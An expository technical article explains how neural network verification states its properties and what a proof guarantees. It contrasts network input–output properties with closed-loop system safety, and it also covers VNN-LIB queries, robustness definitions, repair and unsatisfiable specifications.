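# Safety verification and formal verification of neural networks: how specifications are stated and what each proof guarantees

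## Two claims that are both called verification

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which are fitted automatically to examples during training. Engineers use such networks to recognise objects in camera images and, increasingly, to steer vehicles and aircraft. Testing a network on some inputs does not show what it does on others. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically how a network behaves on every input in a precisely described set, including inputs that nobody has tested.

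Verifying a neural network can mean proving either of two claims. The first is that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. The second is that a whole system containing the network, such as an aircraft it steers, never reaches a dangerous state in any permitted run. Neither claim implies the other without further premises.

### The network as a fixed function

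Once training ends, a network's weights no longer change, so in exact arithmetic the same input always gives the same output, and the network is a mathematical function. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as a graph of simple operations that together map *n* real numbers to *m* real numbers. Many operations multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. Others are activation functions, which make the network non-linear. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the larger of zero and its input. For example, a network that computes 2*x* + 1 and then applies a ReLU is the function max(0, 2*x* + 1).

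Even a tiny network can be hard to read. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives one with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and three ReLU units:

output = 0.24·ReLU(0.33*a* + 0.2*b*) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1*a* + 1.13*b*) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03*a* − 1.03*b*) + 0.07

The inputs (3, 2) give 3.049 and the inputs (4, 9) give 9.026, so the network seems to return roughly the larger of its two inputs. A network property is a precise statement about a network's outputs for every input in a stated set. One example is the statement that the output stays within 0.1 of the larger input whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10. The inputs (10, 0) refute this property because they give 10.853. An input that violates a property is called a counterexample, and one is enough to refute it. The counterexamples here all lie in a thin wedge where the second input is less than about an eleventh of the first. The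 wedge takes up under 5% of the square of permitted inputs, so a handful of random tests would probably miss it. The weaker property that the output stays within 0.9 of the larger input is true over the whole square.

A specification is the full set of properties that a network or system must satisfy. For most networks, it cannot completely describe correct behaviour. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. People can instead write partial requirements, each with a precondition that selects the inputs it covers and a postcondition that the outputs for those inputs must meet.

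Formal verification of a network means proving or refuting such a property by reasoning that covers every input in the stated set. Programs that do this, called verifiers, can return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard terms for their quality. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true. It is complete if it declares every true property true, though this may take a very long time. Either is easy to achieve without the other. For example, a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and one that searched for counterexamples for a minute and declared the property true if it found none would be complete.

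Anyone who relies on the answer "true" is relying on the verifier's soundness. The field's annual contest penalises wrong answers heavily: a correct proof or refutation earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reports a violation, because the organisers can check its counterexample by running the network on it.

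### The system as a loop

A system has a state: a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that describes it at one moment. When a network controls the system, the state changes under the network's commands. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one time step as

next state = *x* + (*F*(*x*) + *B*·*u*(*x*) + *ε*)·*δ*

Here *x* is the current state and *u*(*x*) is the network's command. *F* describes how the state would change if the command were zero, and the matrix *B* converts the command into its effect on the state. The term *ε* is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from a permitted set, and *δ* is the length of the step. The plant is the physical process that these equations describe. The closed loop is the repeated cycle in which each command changes the state and the new state becomes the network's next input.

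The designer then marks some states as unsafe, for instance every state in which two aircraft are closer than a set distance. Akinwande and colleagues require that, for any permitted starting state and any permitted disturbance, no run reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps *T*, called the horizon. Proving such a claim is safety verification of a system. The network is only one part of that system, and a network property describes the network alone. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) writes the system claim as Φ(*W*(*S*(*N*))), where the safety condition Φ applies to the physical world *W*, which contains the software *S*, which calls the network *N*.

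### What "safety" meant before neural networks

The word "safety" had a technical meaning in computer science decades earlier. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided what must be proved about a program into two kinds, and used the term "safety property" for a requirement that something will not happen. In its first example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size while another takes them out. The safety property is that the first process never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one.

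*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the idea. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of acceptable runs. A property *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite opening stretch that cannot be continued into any run in *P*. The violation happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing later undoes it. For example, if a car hits a wall in the third second, the first three seconds refute the claim that it never hits a wall. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "the car eventually arrives", and no finite stretch of driving can refute that. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because a run that passes the deadline without arriving has already violated it.

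One finite run that violates a safety claim about a system is therefore enough to refute it. Proving the claim requires accounting for every permitted run, which takes different methods from those that work on a network alone.

### A car that brakes too late

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². A network takes the distance to the obstacle as input and controls the brakes. Suppose a sound verifier has proved that the network commands full braking whenever that distance is at most 10 m. Properties of this form are common in the field. For example, *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes a "safety property" whose precondition covers situations near an obstacle and whose postcondition specifies the action to avoid there.

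Stopping from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), or 400/10 = 40 m here. If the network leaves the brakes off until the gap is 10 m, the car is still doing 20 m/s at that point (ignoring drag). It then brakes as hard as it can over the remaining 10 m, which takes about half a second, and hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2·5·10) = √300, or about 17 m/s, with three quarters of its kinetic energy left. The proof is correct, but the property covers only gaps up to 10 m and requires nothing of the network at 40 m, where braking would have prevented the collision. The property also leaves out how quickly the car can stop, which is a fact about the plant. An adequate rule would have to tie the gap to the speed and the strength of the brakes.

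The implication also fails in the other direction, since a system can be safe even if its network violates the property. Suppose another network commands full braking once the gap falls to 60 m, but releases the brakes at any gap of 10 m or less, perhaps because its training data contained no such situations. The verifier finds a counterexample at a gap of 5 m, where the network commands no braking. Yet a car that starts 100 m away at 20 m/s begins to brake at 60 m, stops with 20 m to spare and stays there, so it never enters the states in which the property fails.

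With the same start, all four combinations are possible:

| When the network commands full braking | Property: full braking at every gap up to 10 m | System: the car never hits the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| At gaps of 10 m or less | True | False (impact at about 17 m/s) |
| At gaps of 60 m or less | True | True (stops 20 m short) |
| At gaps of 60 m or less, except those of 10 m or less | False | True (stops 20 m short) |
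| Never | False | False (impact at 20 m/s) |

The third network is safe because of the starting conditions. If a van pulls out 8 m ahead of the car, the run begins in a state where the property fails, and the car hits the van. The system claim therefore rests on premises about the permitted starting states and the strength of the brakes, and a proof about the network establishes neither. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the general rule that a proved property of a component helps to establish a system's safety only when someone has also justified the component's assumptions and its interfaces with the rest of the system.

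### How one word came to cover both claims

Control engineers use "safety verification" for the claim about systems. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) defines the problem as proving that no trajectory of a system can enter a given set of unsafe states. The paper covers systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches and does not involve neural networks.

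In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella instead called a network safe when its output stays within fixed bounds for every possible input. They trained a network to predict, from six joint angles, where the tip of an industrial robot arm would be along one axis. Every position in the training data lay between −0.35 m and 0.35 m. Their tool showed that some inputs push the prediction outside ±0.55 m, and proved that none pushes it outside ±0.575 m. "Safe" here describes the predicted number, and whether the arm hits anything depends on how the rest of the machine uses it.

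The best-known case is *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2017), which defines an image classifier as safe at a given image if it assigns the same class to everything in a chosen region around that image. Huang and colleagues note that others call this pointwise robustness or local adversarial robustness. They used this definition because image classification has no formal specification, whereas stability under small changes can be stated and checked. But the class need not be correct, so a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is "safe" at that image if it makes the same mistake throughout the region.

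Huang and colleagues defended the choice of word by arguing that the safety of a decision reduces to the correct behaviour of the learned component. The braking car example counts against this argument, because the car crashes even though its network fully satisfies its specification.

Network researchers' use of "safety" fits Lamport's 1977 definition. One of his examples of a safety property is partial correctness, which means that a program that starts with a correct input never stops with a wrong output. A network property has the same form, where the run is a single evaluation of the network and the bad event is a forbidden output. Readers who take "safety" in its everyday sense may assume that the bad event is a crash, an overdose or a collision, but none of these appears in the formula.

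Current writing has no single convention for the word "safety". *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies "safety property" to any rule that maps a set of inputs to a set of permitted outputs, and gives robustness as the most famous example. In *Vancomycert*, a study of automated antibiotic dosing, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) list safety and robustness as separate classes of network property, but also use "safety" for the claim that the drug's concentration in a patient's blood never passes a limit. Albarghouthi defines safety as never getting into a bad state. One of the examples given, that a robot must keep out of a dangerous part of a plant, is a claim about a system. Another, that a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left, is a claim about inputs and outputs.

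The two kinds of research are easier to tell apart than their names. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes one line of work that analyses networks in isolation and another that studies the safety of closed-loop systems containing them. A project may need both. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Engineers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and aspects of the closed loop.

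From here on, "safety verification" has the control engineers' meaning and applies only to systems. A statement about a network's inputs and outputs is called a network property, even if the outputs it forbids are dangerous. Huang and colleagues used "safety" to mean local robustness, the property that a classifier gives the same answer for all inputs within a set distance of a given input.

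## How a network property is written down

Nearly every network property has the same form. For a network *f*, a precondition *P* and a postcondition *Q*, it is

for every input *x*: if *P*(*x*) holds, then *Q*(*f*(*x*)) holds

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that the precondition and the postcondition are usually both linear. A linear condition multiplies each number by a constant, adds the results and compares the total with a limit, as in 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 3. The most common precondition is a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit. Typical postconditions limit an output or require one output to exceed another.

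"And" and "or" join such conditions. An "or" in the precondition adds little difficulty, because the property splits into two that a verifier can check separately. For example, a rule for intruders on the left or on the right is the same as one rule for each side. An "or" in the postcondition does not split in this way. If a network must advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left", it may give the first answer for some inputs and the second for others, so neither answer has to hold for every input.

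### The main kinds of property

The simplest kind of property is an output bound, *l* ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *u* for every input *x* in a box. One example is the claim that a robot arm's predicted position stays within ±0.575 m.

Domain rules depend on what the inputs and outputs mean. The best-known ones concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested ten properties on a version of the system made up of 45 small networks. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network applies. Each network takes five numbers and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

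Property 3 is meant for an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. Its precondition is a box:

| Input | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | About 460 to 550 m |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | Within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | At least 3.10 rad | Nearly opposite |
| Own speed | At least 980 ft/s | About 300 m/s |
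| Intruder's speed | At least 960 ft/s | About 290 m/s |

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so any of the four turns satisfies it. The formula is also narrower than its description in words. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder with a relative heading of −3.12 rad is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, but it does not meet the precondition. At these speeds, the two aircraft would pass each other in less than a second.

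The usual property for image classifiers is local robustness. For a reference image *r* that belongs to class *k*, the property is

if |*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*, then *f*ₖ(*x*) > *f*ⱼ(*x*) for every other class *j*

The precondition is a box centred on *r*. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the images have 3,072 pixel values and *ε* is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Other measures of distance give other shapes. Bollig limits the sum of the changes instead, so one pixel may change a lot if the rest hardly change.

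Monotonicity means that raising a certain input never lowers the output:

if *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*′ᵢ and the other inputs are equal, then *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′)

Database software may use a network to estimate how many records a search will return, and widening the search should not reduce the estimate. This property does not fit the standard form, because it compares two runs of the network. Fixing one of the two inputs makes it fit, because the output for that input is then a known number and the property becomes a bound on the other output. Engineers at the aerospace company Collins did something similar for networks that predict how long a machine part will last. Their monotonicity properties cover only shifts of 5% to 20% from given points.

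Cordeiro and colleagues use the term hyper-properties for requirements that must hold for any input, and not just near known data. Their standard example is global robustness, which also compares two runs:

if |*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ| ≤ *δ* for every *i*, then |*f*ⱼ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*′)| ≤ *ε* for every output *j*

Here neither input is fixed. The formula compares scores rather than classes because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together, so a version that compared classes would be false for almost any useful classifier. Another solution, which Cordeiro and colleagues call confidence-based robustness, lets the class change near the boundary. Katz and colleagues checked global robustness by placing two copies of the network side by side. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only with small networks.

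Fairness can also be specified by comparing two runs of the network. In Bollig's example, a network that decides on loans must give the same decision to any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender.

An equivalence property compares two networks *f* and *g*. It requires either that |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *δ* for every *x* in a stated set, or that both networks choose the same class for every such *x*. If it holds, engineers can replace a large network with a smaller one on those inputs. Neither version implies the other, because two networks can choose the same class with very different scores, and networks with nearly equal scores can choose different classes when the top two scores are close.

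Some requirements are not linear. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum slowed by friction. A pendulum of mass *m* and length *l*, at height *h* and turning at speed *ω*, has energy *mgh* + ½*ml*²*ω*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. They require that the predicted state never have more energy than the current one. This property is nonlinear because the energy formula squares *ω*, and its postcondition refers to the input as well as the output. Another of their properties treats some classification mistakes as worse than others. For a self-driving car, for example, confusing a tree with a car is worse than confusing a dog with a cat. The property assigns a distance to each pair of classes and limits the average distance between the true class and the predicted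 one, weighted by the network's probabilities. To cover all these cases, Qin and colleagues write a property as *F*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ 0 for every *x* in a stated set.

### The VNN-LIB query format

Verifiers usually read properties from a file in a text format called VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of the format's first version. The network is in a separate file, normally in ONNX, a common format for moving networks between programs.

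A VNN-LIB file contains a query, which is a list of conditions that a counterexample must meet. The user therefore writes the precondition unchanged and negates the postcondition. The answer UNSAT then means that the property is true.

Take the earlier three-ReLU network and the property that its output never exceeds the larger of its two inputs by more than 0.1 when both lie between 0 and 10. A counterexample must have an output more than 0.1 above each of the inputs. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, after an opening line that gives the version, the query is:

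```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 10.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 10.0))
(assert (> Y[0] (+ X[0] 0.1)))
(assert (> Y[0] (+ X[1] 0.1)))
```

The first three lines declare a network with two inputs and one output. Each assertion puts the operator first, so the last one means *Y*₀ > *X*₁ + 0.1. The earlier counterexample, (10, 0), satisfies all six assertions, so the correct answer is SAT.

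Each extra input adds two lines to a file like this. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of local robustness for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes, which takes one line to state in mathematics and a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four gaps in version 1.0 and describe how the new version fills them:

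| Missing from version 1.0 | Consequence | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A formal syntax | Verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the format | Has a formal grammar |
| Number types | Authors could not state which kind of number a proof should cover | Requires a type for every input and output, such as 32-bit floating point |
| A formal semantics | Nobody could prove that a tool read or wrote queries correctly | Defines the exact mathematical question that each query asks |
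| Support for several networks | Authors had to merge networks into one file | Allows several networks, each with several inputs and outputs |

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version and free software libraries that read it in December 2025.

To compare two runs of one network, an author now declares the network twice and marks the second declaration "equal-to" the first. For two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as one network before and after retraining, the author uses "isomorphic-to" instead. Both marks let a verifier reuse its results for one network when it analyses the other. Authors can also refer to values inside a network, which version 1.0 did not allow.

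The semantics was the hardest gap to fill, because the meaning of a query also depends on the ONNX file. ONNX keeps changing and has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a formula.

Roy and colleagues deal with this through what they call a network theory. It is an interface: a list of everything that a network format must define before a VNN-LIB query has an exact meaning. The main items are:

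- the types of number, and the set of values that each type contains;
- the mathematical function that a given network file computes, including the values at its internal points;
- the meaning of addition, multiplication and comparison for each type of number.

The rest of the standard refers only to this interface. If a future version of ONNX adds a new number type, the definitions behind the interface will need to change, but VNN-LIB stays the same. The type "real" in the example above selects a different network theory, in which the same file stands for a function on exact real numbers. An author who chooses "real" accepts that the result may not hold for the program that runs, because that program rounds its numbers. Roy and colleagues also formalized the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks proofs, to check that its parts are consistent.

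The interface has a place for a semantics of ONNX but does not define one. A working group began writing one for part of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release date by 2026. Until somebody finishes that work, two verifiers can follow VNN-LIB 2.0 exactly and still interpret the same network file as different functions.

Ladner and colleagues report quick adoption of version 2.0 at VNN-COMP 2026, the field's annual contest. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Verifiers could read most of the new files and used version 1.0 when they encountered something they did not support. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year. So far, the new version has mostly changed the notation, since a benchmark that also exists in version 1.0 cannot depend on the new features. The four benchmarks without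 a 1.0 version contained 200 of the contest's 3,618 problems, or about 6%. Judging by their names, these benchmarks involve monotonicity, pairs of networks, non-linear conditions and several kinds of input.

### Building the property into the network

When the format could not express a condition, authors often moved part of the condition into the network file. In one benchmark from electrical engineering, for example, the networks predict how to run a power grid, and the property is that no prediction violates the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance. Checking those limits requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not have. The network files therefore include extra layers that compute the size of each violation from the prediction. The network under test is the predictor plus these layers, and the property is a simple bound on their output.

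The LinearizeNN benchmark tests whether a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays close to a simple linear formula, so the permitted output depends on the input. VNN-LIB could not express this directly at the time, so the benchmark adds a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a layer that computes the linear formula. Version 2.0 removes the need for these additions because an assertion can compare outputs with inputs directly, as in the example above. Version 2.0 does not help with the power grid, because its only arithmetic is addition, subtraction and multiplication.

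In a third benchmark, cersyve, each network file contains the controller and the equations of the plant it controls. The verifier still proves a property of a fixed function, but part of that function models a physical system.

With these additions, a reader who looks only at the VNN-LIB file for the power grid sees a limit on a number but cannot tell what the number measures. If the added layers contain a mistake, the verifier proves the wrong property. Roy and colleagues object that a merged file is not the file that runs in practice. One group's database index used several small networks, with the first choosing which to run next. Verifiers could not handle that choice, so the group trained a single larger network to replace them all. A proof about the larger network does not cover the original index.

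### Vehicle and CAISAR

VNN-LIB is a poor language for people to write in, even in version 2.0. Two higher-level languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, let an author write a property much as it appears in a textbook, and translate it into queries automatically.

One problem they address is that networks rarely work in everyday units, a mismatch researchers call the embedding gap. Before an ACAS Xu network runs, other software rescales each input by subtracting an average and dividing by a range. The network's scores are also on a rescaled range. One of the ten properties limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) lists constants for this score that make the limit on the raw network output (1,500 − 7.519)/373.95, or about 3.991. An expert on aircraft would not recognise that number, and a mistake in the conversion would be easy to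 miss. In both languages, the user states the rescaling once and writes the property in feet and radians.

The languages also translate "for all" statements, which takes several steps. For example, a network that recognises handwritten digits is locally robust if, for every permitted change to an image, the correct digit scores higher than each of the other nine.

1. The software turns the statement into a search for a counterexample: is there a permitted change for which some other digit scores at least as high?
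2. VNN-LIB has no variable for "the change", only for the network's inputs and outputs. The software rewrites the change as the new image minus the original one, which turns limits on the change into limits on the inputs.
3. "For every pixel" covers a fixed list, so it becomes a pair of assertions for each pixel.
4. "Some other digit" becomes an "or" with nine parts. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, a page of its manual, many verifiers do not support "or". For those, the software writes nine separate queries.

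The property is true for that image only if all nine queries return UNSAT. For a set of 10,000 images, that makes 90,000 queries.

Some statements cannot be translated into a query, because a query can only check whether something exists. For example, "for every output *y* there is an input *x* with *f*(*x*) = *y*" combines "for all" with "there is". CAISAR does not directly support such combinations. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide them in principle for ReLU networks, so the limitation is in current tools.

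Vehicle and CAISAR also let a specification refer to a dataset. Nobody can define the set of all realistic photographs, so specifications usually require correct behaviour in a small region around each example in a dataset. Copying thousands or millions of examples into a specification is impractical, so both tools read them from a separate file and create one property for each.

*Vehicle* (2024) describes software that translates one specification into a training objective for the network, queries for verifiers, and statements that a proof assistant can use in a proof about a larger program. The software also checks array sizes before verification starts, so it catches an image of the wrong shape. CAISAR works with more verifiers than Vehicle, including the winners of VNN-COMP, and can run several of them on the same property.

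CAISAR also automates building conditions into the network. If a property contains arithmetic on the inputs or feeds one network's output into another, CAISAR combines the operations and networks into a single larger network and leaves a simple condition on its output. The larger network is harder to verify. Alberti and colleagues tested the ten ACAS Xu properties, first with the numbers already rescaled and then with the rescaling built into the network. Within the time limit, a verifier called PyRAT proved six properties in the first form but only two in the second. They also wrote a short specification that the first outputs of two five-input networks never differ by more than 0.125, and every verifier they tried on it ran out of time.

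## What it means for a specification to be satisfiable

The word "satisfiable" can describe a verifier's query or a specification, and both uses differ from asking whether a particular network satisfies its specification. If the query is satisfiable, the network violates its specification.

Suppose a network has a single weight, *f*(*x*) = *wx*, and training has set *w* to 1. The specification's only property is that the output is at most 0.5 for every input between 0 and 1. In the table, *P* and *Q* are again the precondition and postcondition, and *f*(*w*, *x*) is the output with weights *w*.

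| Question | In symbols | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Does the query have a solution? | There is an *x* such that *P*(*x*) holds and *Q*(*f*(*x*)) does not | Yes: *x* = 0.8 |
| Does this network satisfy the specification? | For every *x*: if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*f*(*x*)) | No |
| Could any network of this shape satisfy it? | There are weights *w* such that, for every *x*: if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*f*(*w*, *x*)) | Yes: *w* = 0.4 |

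### Why SAT means that the property fails

The property "if *P*(*x*) holds, then *Q*(*f*(*x*)) holds" is true for every *x* exactly when there is no counterexample, meaning an *x* for which *P*(*x*) holds and *Q*(*f*(*x*)) does not. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) uses this equivalence to turn a property into a search for a counterexample. The query combines the precondition with the negated postcondition, so the property fails if the result is SAT and holds if it is UNSAT.

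VNN-COMP follows the same convention. Ladner and colleagues explain that a verifier there proves a property by showing that the specification file is unsatisfiable. Elsewhere, an "unsatisfiable specification" is one that no network could meet. From here on, the phrase has only this second meaning.

Small tolerances can change the answer to a query. With *w* = 0.5, the output of the one-weight network never exceeds 0.5 on the permitted inputs, so the query is UNSAT. But a checker that allowed errors of 0.0001 in the input limits would accept the input 1.0001 as a counterexample. Earlier contests allowed such errors, so in principle one verifier could prove a property, another could report a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet its limits exactly. If its output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the counterexample still earns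 full points but does not count against a verifier that answered UNSAT.

### Repair as a search over weights

When a network violates its specification, engineers can search for weights that satisfy it. This problem is harder than verification because the weights are unknown and the specification must still hold for every input. Cohen and Stricman use a general-purpose solver on this problem, the last formula in the table, but their method works only for networks with up to a few hundred weights.

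*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) adds a measure of how well the network does its job, such as its error on the training data or how little its weights have changed. Repair then means finding the weights that score best on this measure among those that satisfy the specification. Without such a measure, *w* = 0 would be an acceptable repair of the one-weight network, even though it makes the output 0 for every input.

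A common method alternates between a verifier, which finds a counterexample, and an optimiser, which adjusts the weights so that the network behaves correctly on all the counterexamples found so far. Whether this process ends can depend on which counterexamples the verifier returns. Suppose the optimiser changes *w* as little as possible. If the verifier returns *x* = 0.8, the optimiser lowers *w* from 1 to 0.625. The network still fails at *x* = 0.9, so the optimiser lowers *w* to about 0.556. It then fails at *x* = 0.95, and so on. The counterexamples can keep approaching 1 without *w* ever reaching 0.5. If the verifier instead returns the worst violation, *x* = 1, the optimiser sets *w* to 0.5 and the repair is finished.

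Boetius and colleagues prove that the method always ends for linear models and single ReLUs if the verifier returns the worst violation, and that it can run forever with arbitrary counterexamples. They could not settle the question for whole networks with bounded inputs, the usual case. In their experiments on ACAS Xu and a digit classifier, the risk of running forever did not matter. Repairs were faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample, because finding the worst one took more time than it saved.

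Repair can succeed only if suitable weights exist, which may depend on the network's architecture. The network *f*(*x*) = *wx* outputs 0 at *x* = 0 whatever its weight, so it cannot satisfy a property that requires an output of at least 1 there. Adding a constant, as in *wx* + *b*, makes the property satisfiable. But if no function meets the specification, a larger network does not help.

### Specifications that contradict themselves

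Properties that are satisfiable one at a time can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the inputs 0 and 0.15 have the labels A and B, and the specification requires the network to assign each input's label to every point within 0.1 of it. The network must then output A from −0.1 to 0.1 and B from 0.05 to 0.25. These intervals overlap between 0.05 and 0.1, where the network would have to output both labels, so no network can satisfy the specification. The conflict disappears only if the radius is below 0.075, because at exactly 0.075 the intervals still share one point.

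The same reasoning works with any number of inputs. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that if a classifier is robust within *ε* of two points and gives them different classes, the points are more than 2*ε* apart. Otherwise, the midpoint would be within *ε* of both and would need both classes.

Checking the properties one by one on a given network does not reveal the conflict. Every network will fail at least one property, and the engineers may blame the training and keep repeating it. They can check for the conflict directly by finding the smallest distance between any two examples with different labels and comparing it with twice the radius. Cohen and Stricman describe another approach, from work on training, which replaces the fixed radius around each example with a region containing every point closer to that example than to any other. These regions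 do not overlap, and in the case above they meet at 0.075.

A system specification can also be impossible to meet. If the car in the earlier example, which needs 40 m to stop, is allowed to start 30 m from the obstacle, no controller can prevent the collision, even though the network property "command full braking at every gap up to 10 m" is still easy to satisfy. The designer has to change the starting states, the speed limit or the brakes.

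### Why global robustness forces a single answer

The earlier formula for global robustness limits changes in scores, because almost every useful classifier fails the version that compares classes:

for all inputs *x* and *y*: if |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*, then class(*x*) = class(*y*)

If the inputs form a box, any classifier that satisfies this formula assigns every input the same class. The straight line between any two inputs *a* and *b* stays inside the box, and we can mark points along it from *a* to *b* so that neighbouring points differ by at most *ε* in every coordinate. The formula requires each point to have the same class as the one before it, so *b* has the same class as *a*. If the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and *ε* = 0.1, ten steps are enough to get from 0 to 1.

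The result holds on any connected domain, meaning one that is not split into separate pieces. Let *S* be the set of inputs with the same class as *a*. Every input within *ε* of a member of *S* is also in *S*, and every input within *ε* of a non-member is also a non-member. *S* and its complement are therefore both open, meaning each contains a small region around each of its points. A connected domain cannot be the union of two non-empty open sets that do not overlap. Since *S* contains *a*, its complement must be empty, so every input has the same class as *a*.

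This result also holds for digital images, which have discrete pixel values, if *ε* is at least one brightness step, because a chain of one-step changes then connects any two images. If *ε* is smaller, the formula compares each image only with itself, so it is true of every classifier.

Real gaps in the domain affect whether a specification is satisfiable. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier methods that divide inputs by categories and compare only inputs in the same division. The class can then change between divisions but not within one, so these methods suit fairness better than robustness.

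### Letting the classifier abstain

Leino and colleagues make global robustness satisfiable by adding an output, ⊥, that means "no prediction". Two inputs within *ε* of each other must then get the same class unless at least one of them gets ⊥. The classifier therefore abstains in a strip at least *ε* wide between the classes.

Their construction uses a number *K*ᵢ for each class *i* that limits how much the class's score can change per unit of distance in the input. Suppose class *j* has the highest score, *y*ⱼ. The classifier answers *j* only if *y*ⱼ is greater than

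*y*ᵢ + (*K*ᵢ + *K*ⱼ)·*ε*/2

for every other class *i*. This allows for the worst case within *ε*/2, where the leading score falls and a rival score rises as fast as possible. Whenever the classifier gives a class, the original network is therefore robust within *ε*/2 of that input. By the midpoint argument, two inputs with different classes must be more than *ε* apart.

For example, let the scores for A and B be *x* and 1 − *x*, so that *K* is 1 for both, and let *ε* be 0.1. The classifier answers A only when *x* is greater than (1 − *x*) + 0.1, that is, when *x* is above 0.55. It answers B when *x* is below 0.45 and abstains in between.

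Leino and colleagues point out that a classifier that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so they discourage abstention during training by treating ⊥ as a wrong answer for every example. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their network classified 63% of images both correctly and with a proof of robustness within a Euclidean distance of 1.58. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) shows that the idea works for any classifier if it keeps its answers only in a region where an analysis has shown them to be stable and abstains everywhere else. The rule in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) gives an input the class of the nearest training example, as measured on the network's internal features, and answers "don't know" if that example is too far away. Abstention therefore always makes global robustness achievable, and the harder question is how often the classifier still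 gives a useful answer.

### Requiring robustness only at high confidence

The other solution, confidence-based robustness, uses the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. Athavale and colleagues (2024) require that if the confidence at *x* is above a threshold *τ*, the classifier must assign every input within *ε* of *x* the same class as *x*. Confidence must therefore be no higher than *τ* near every class boundary.

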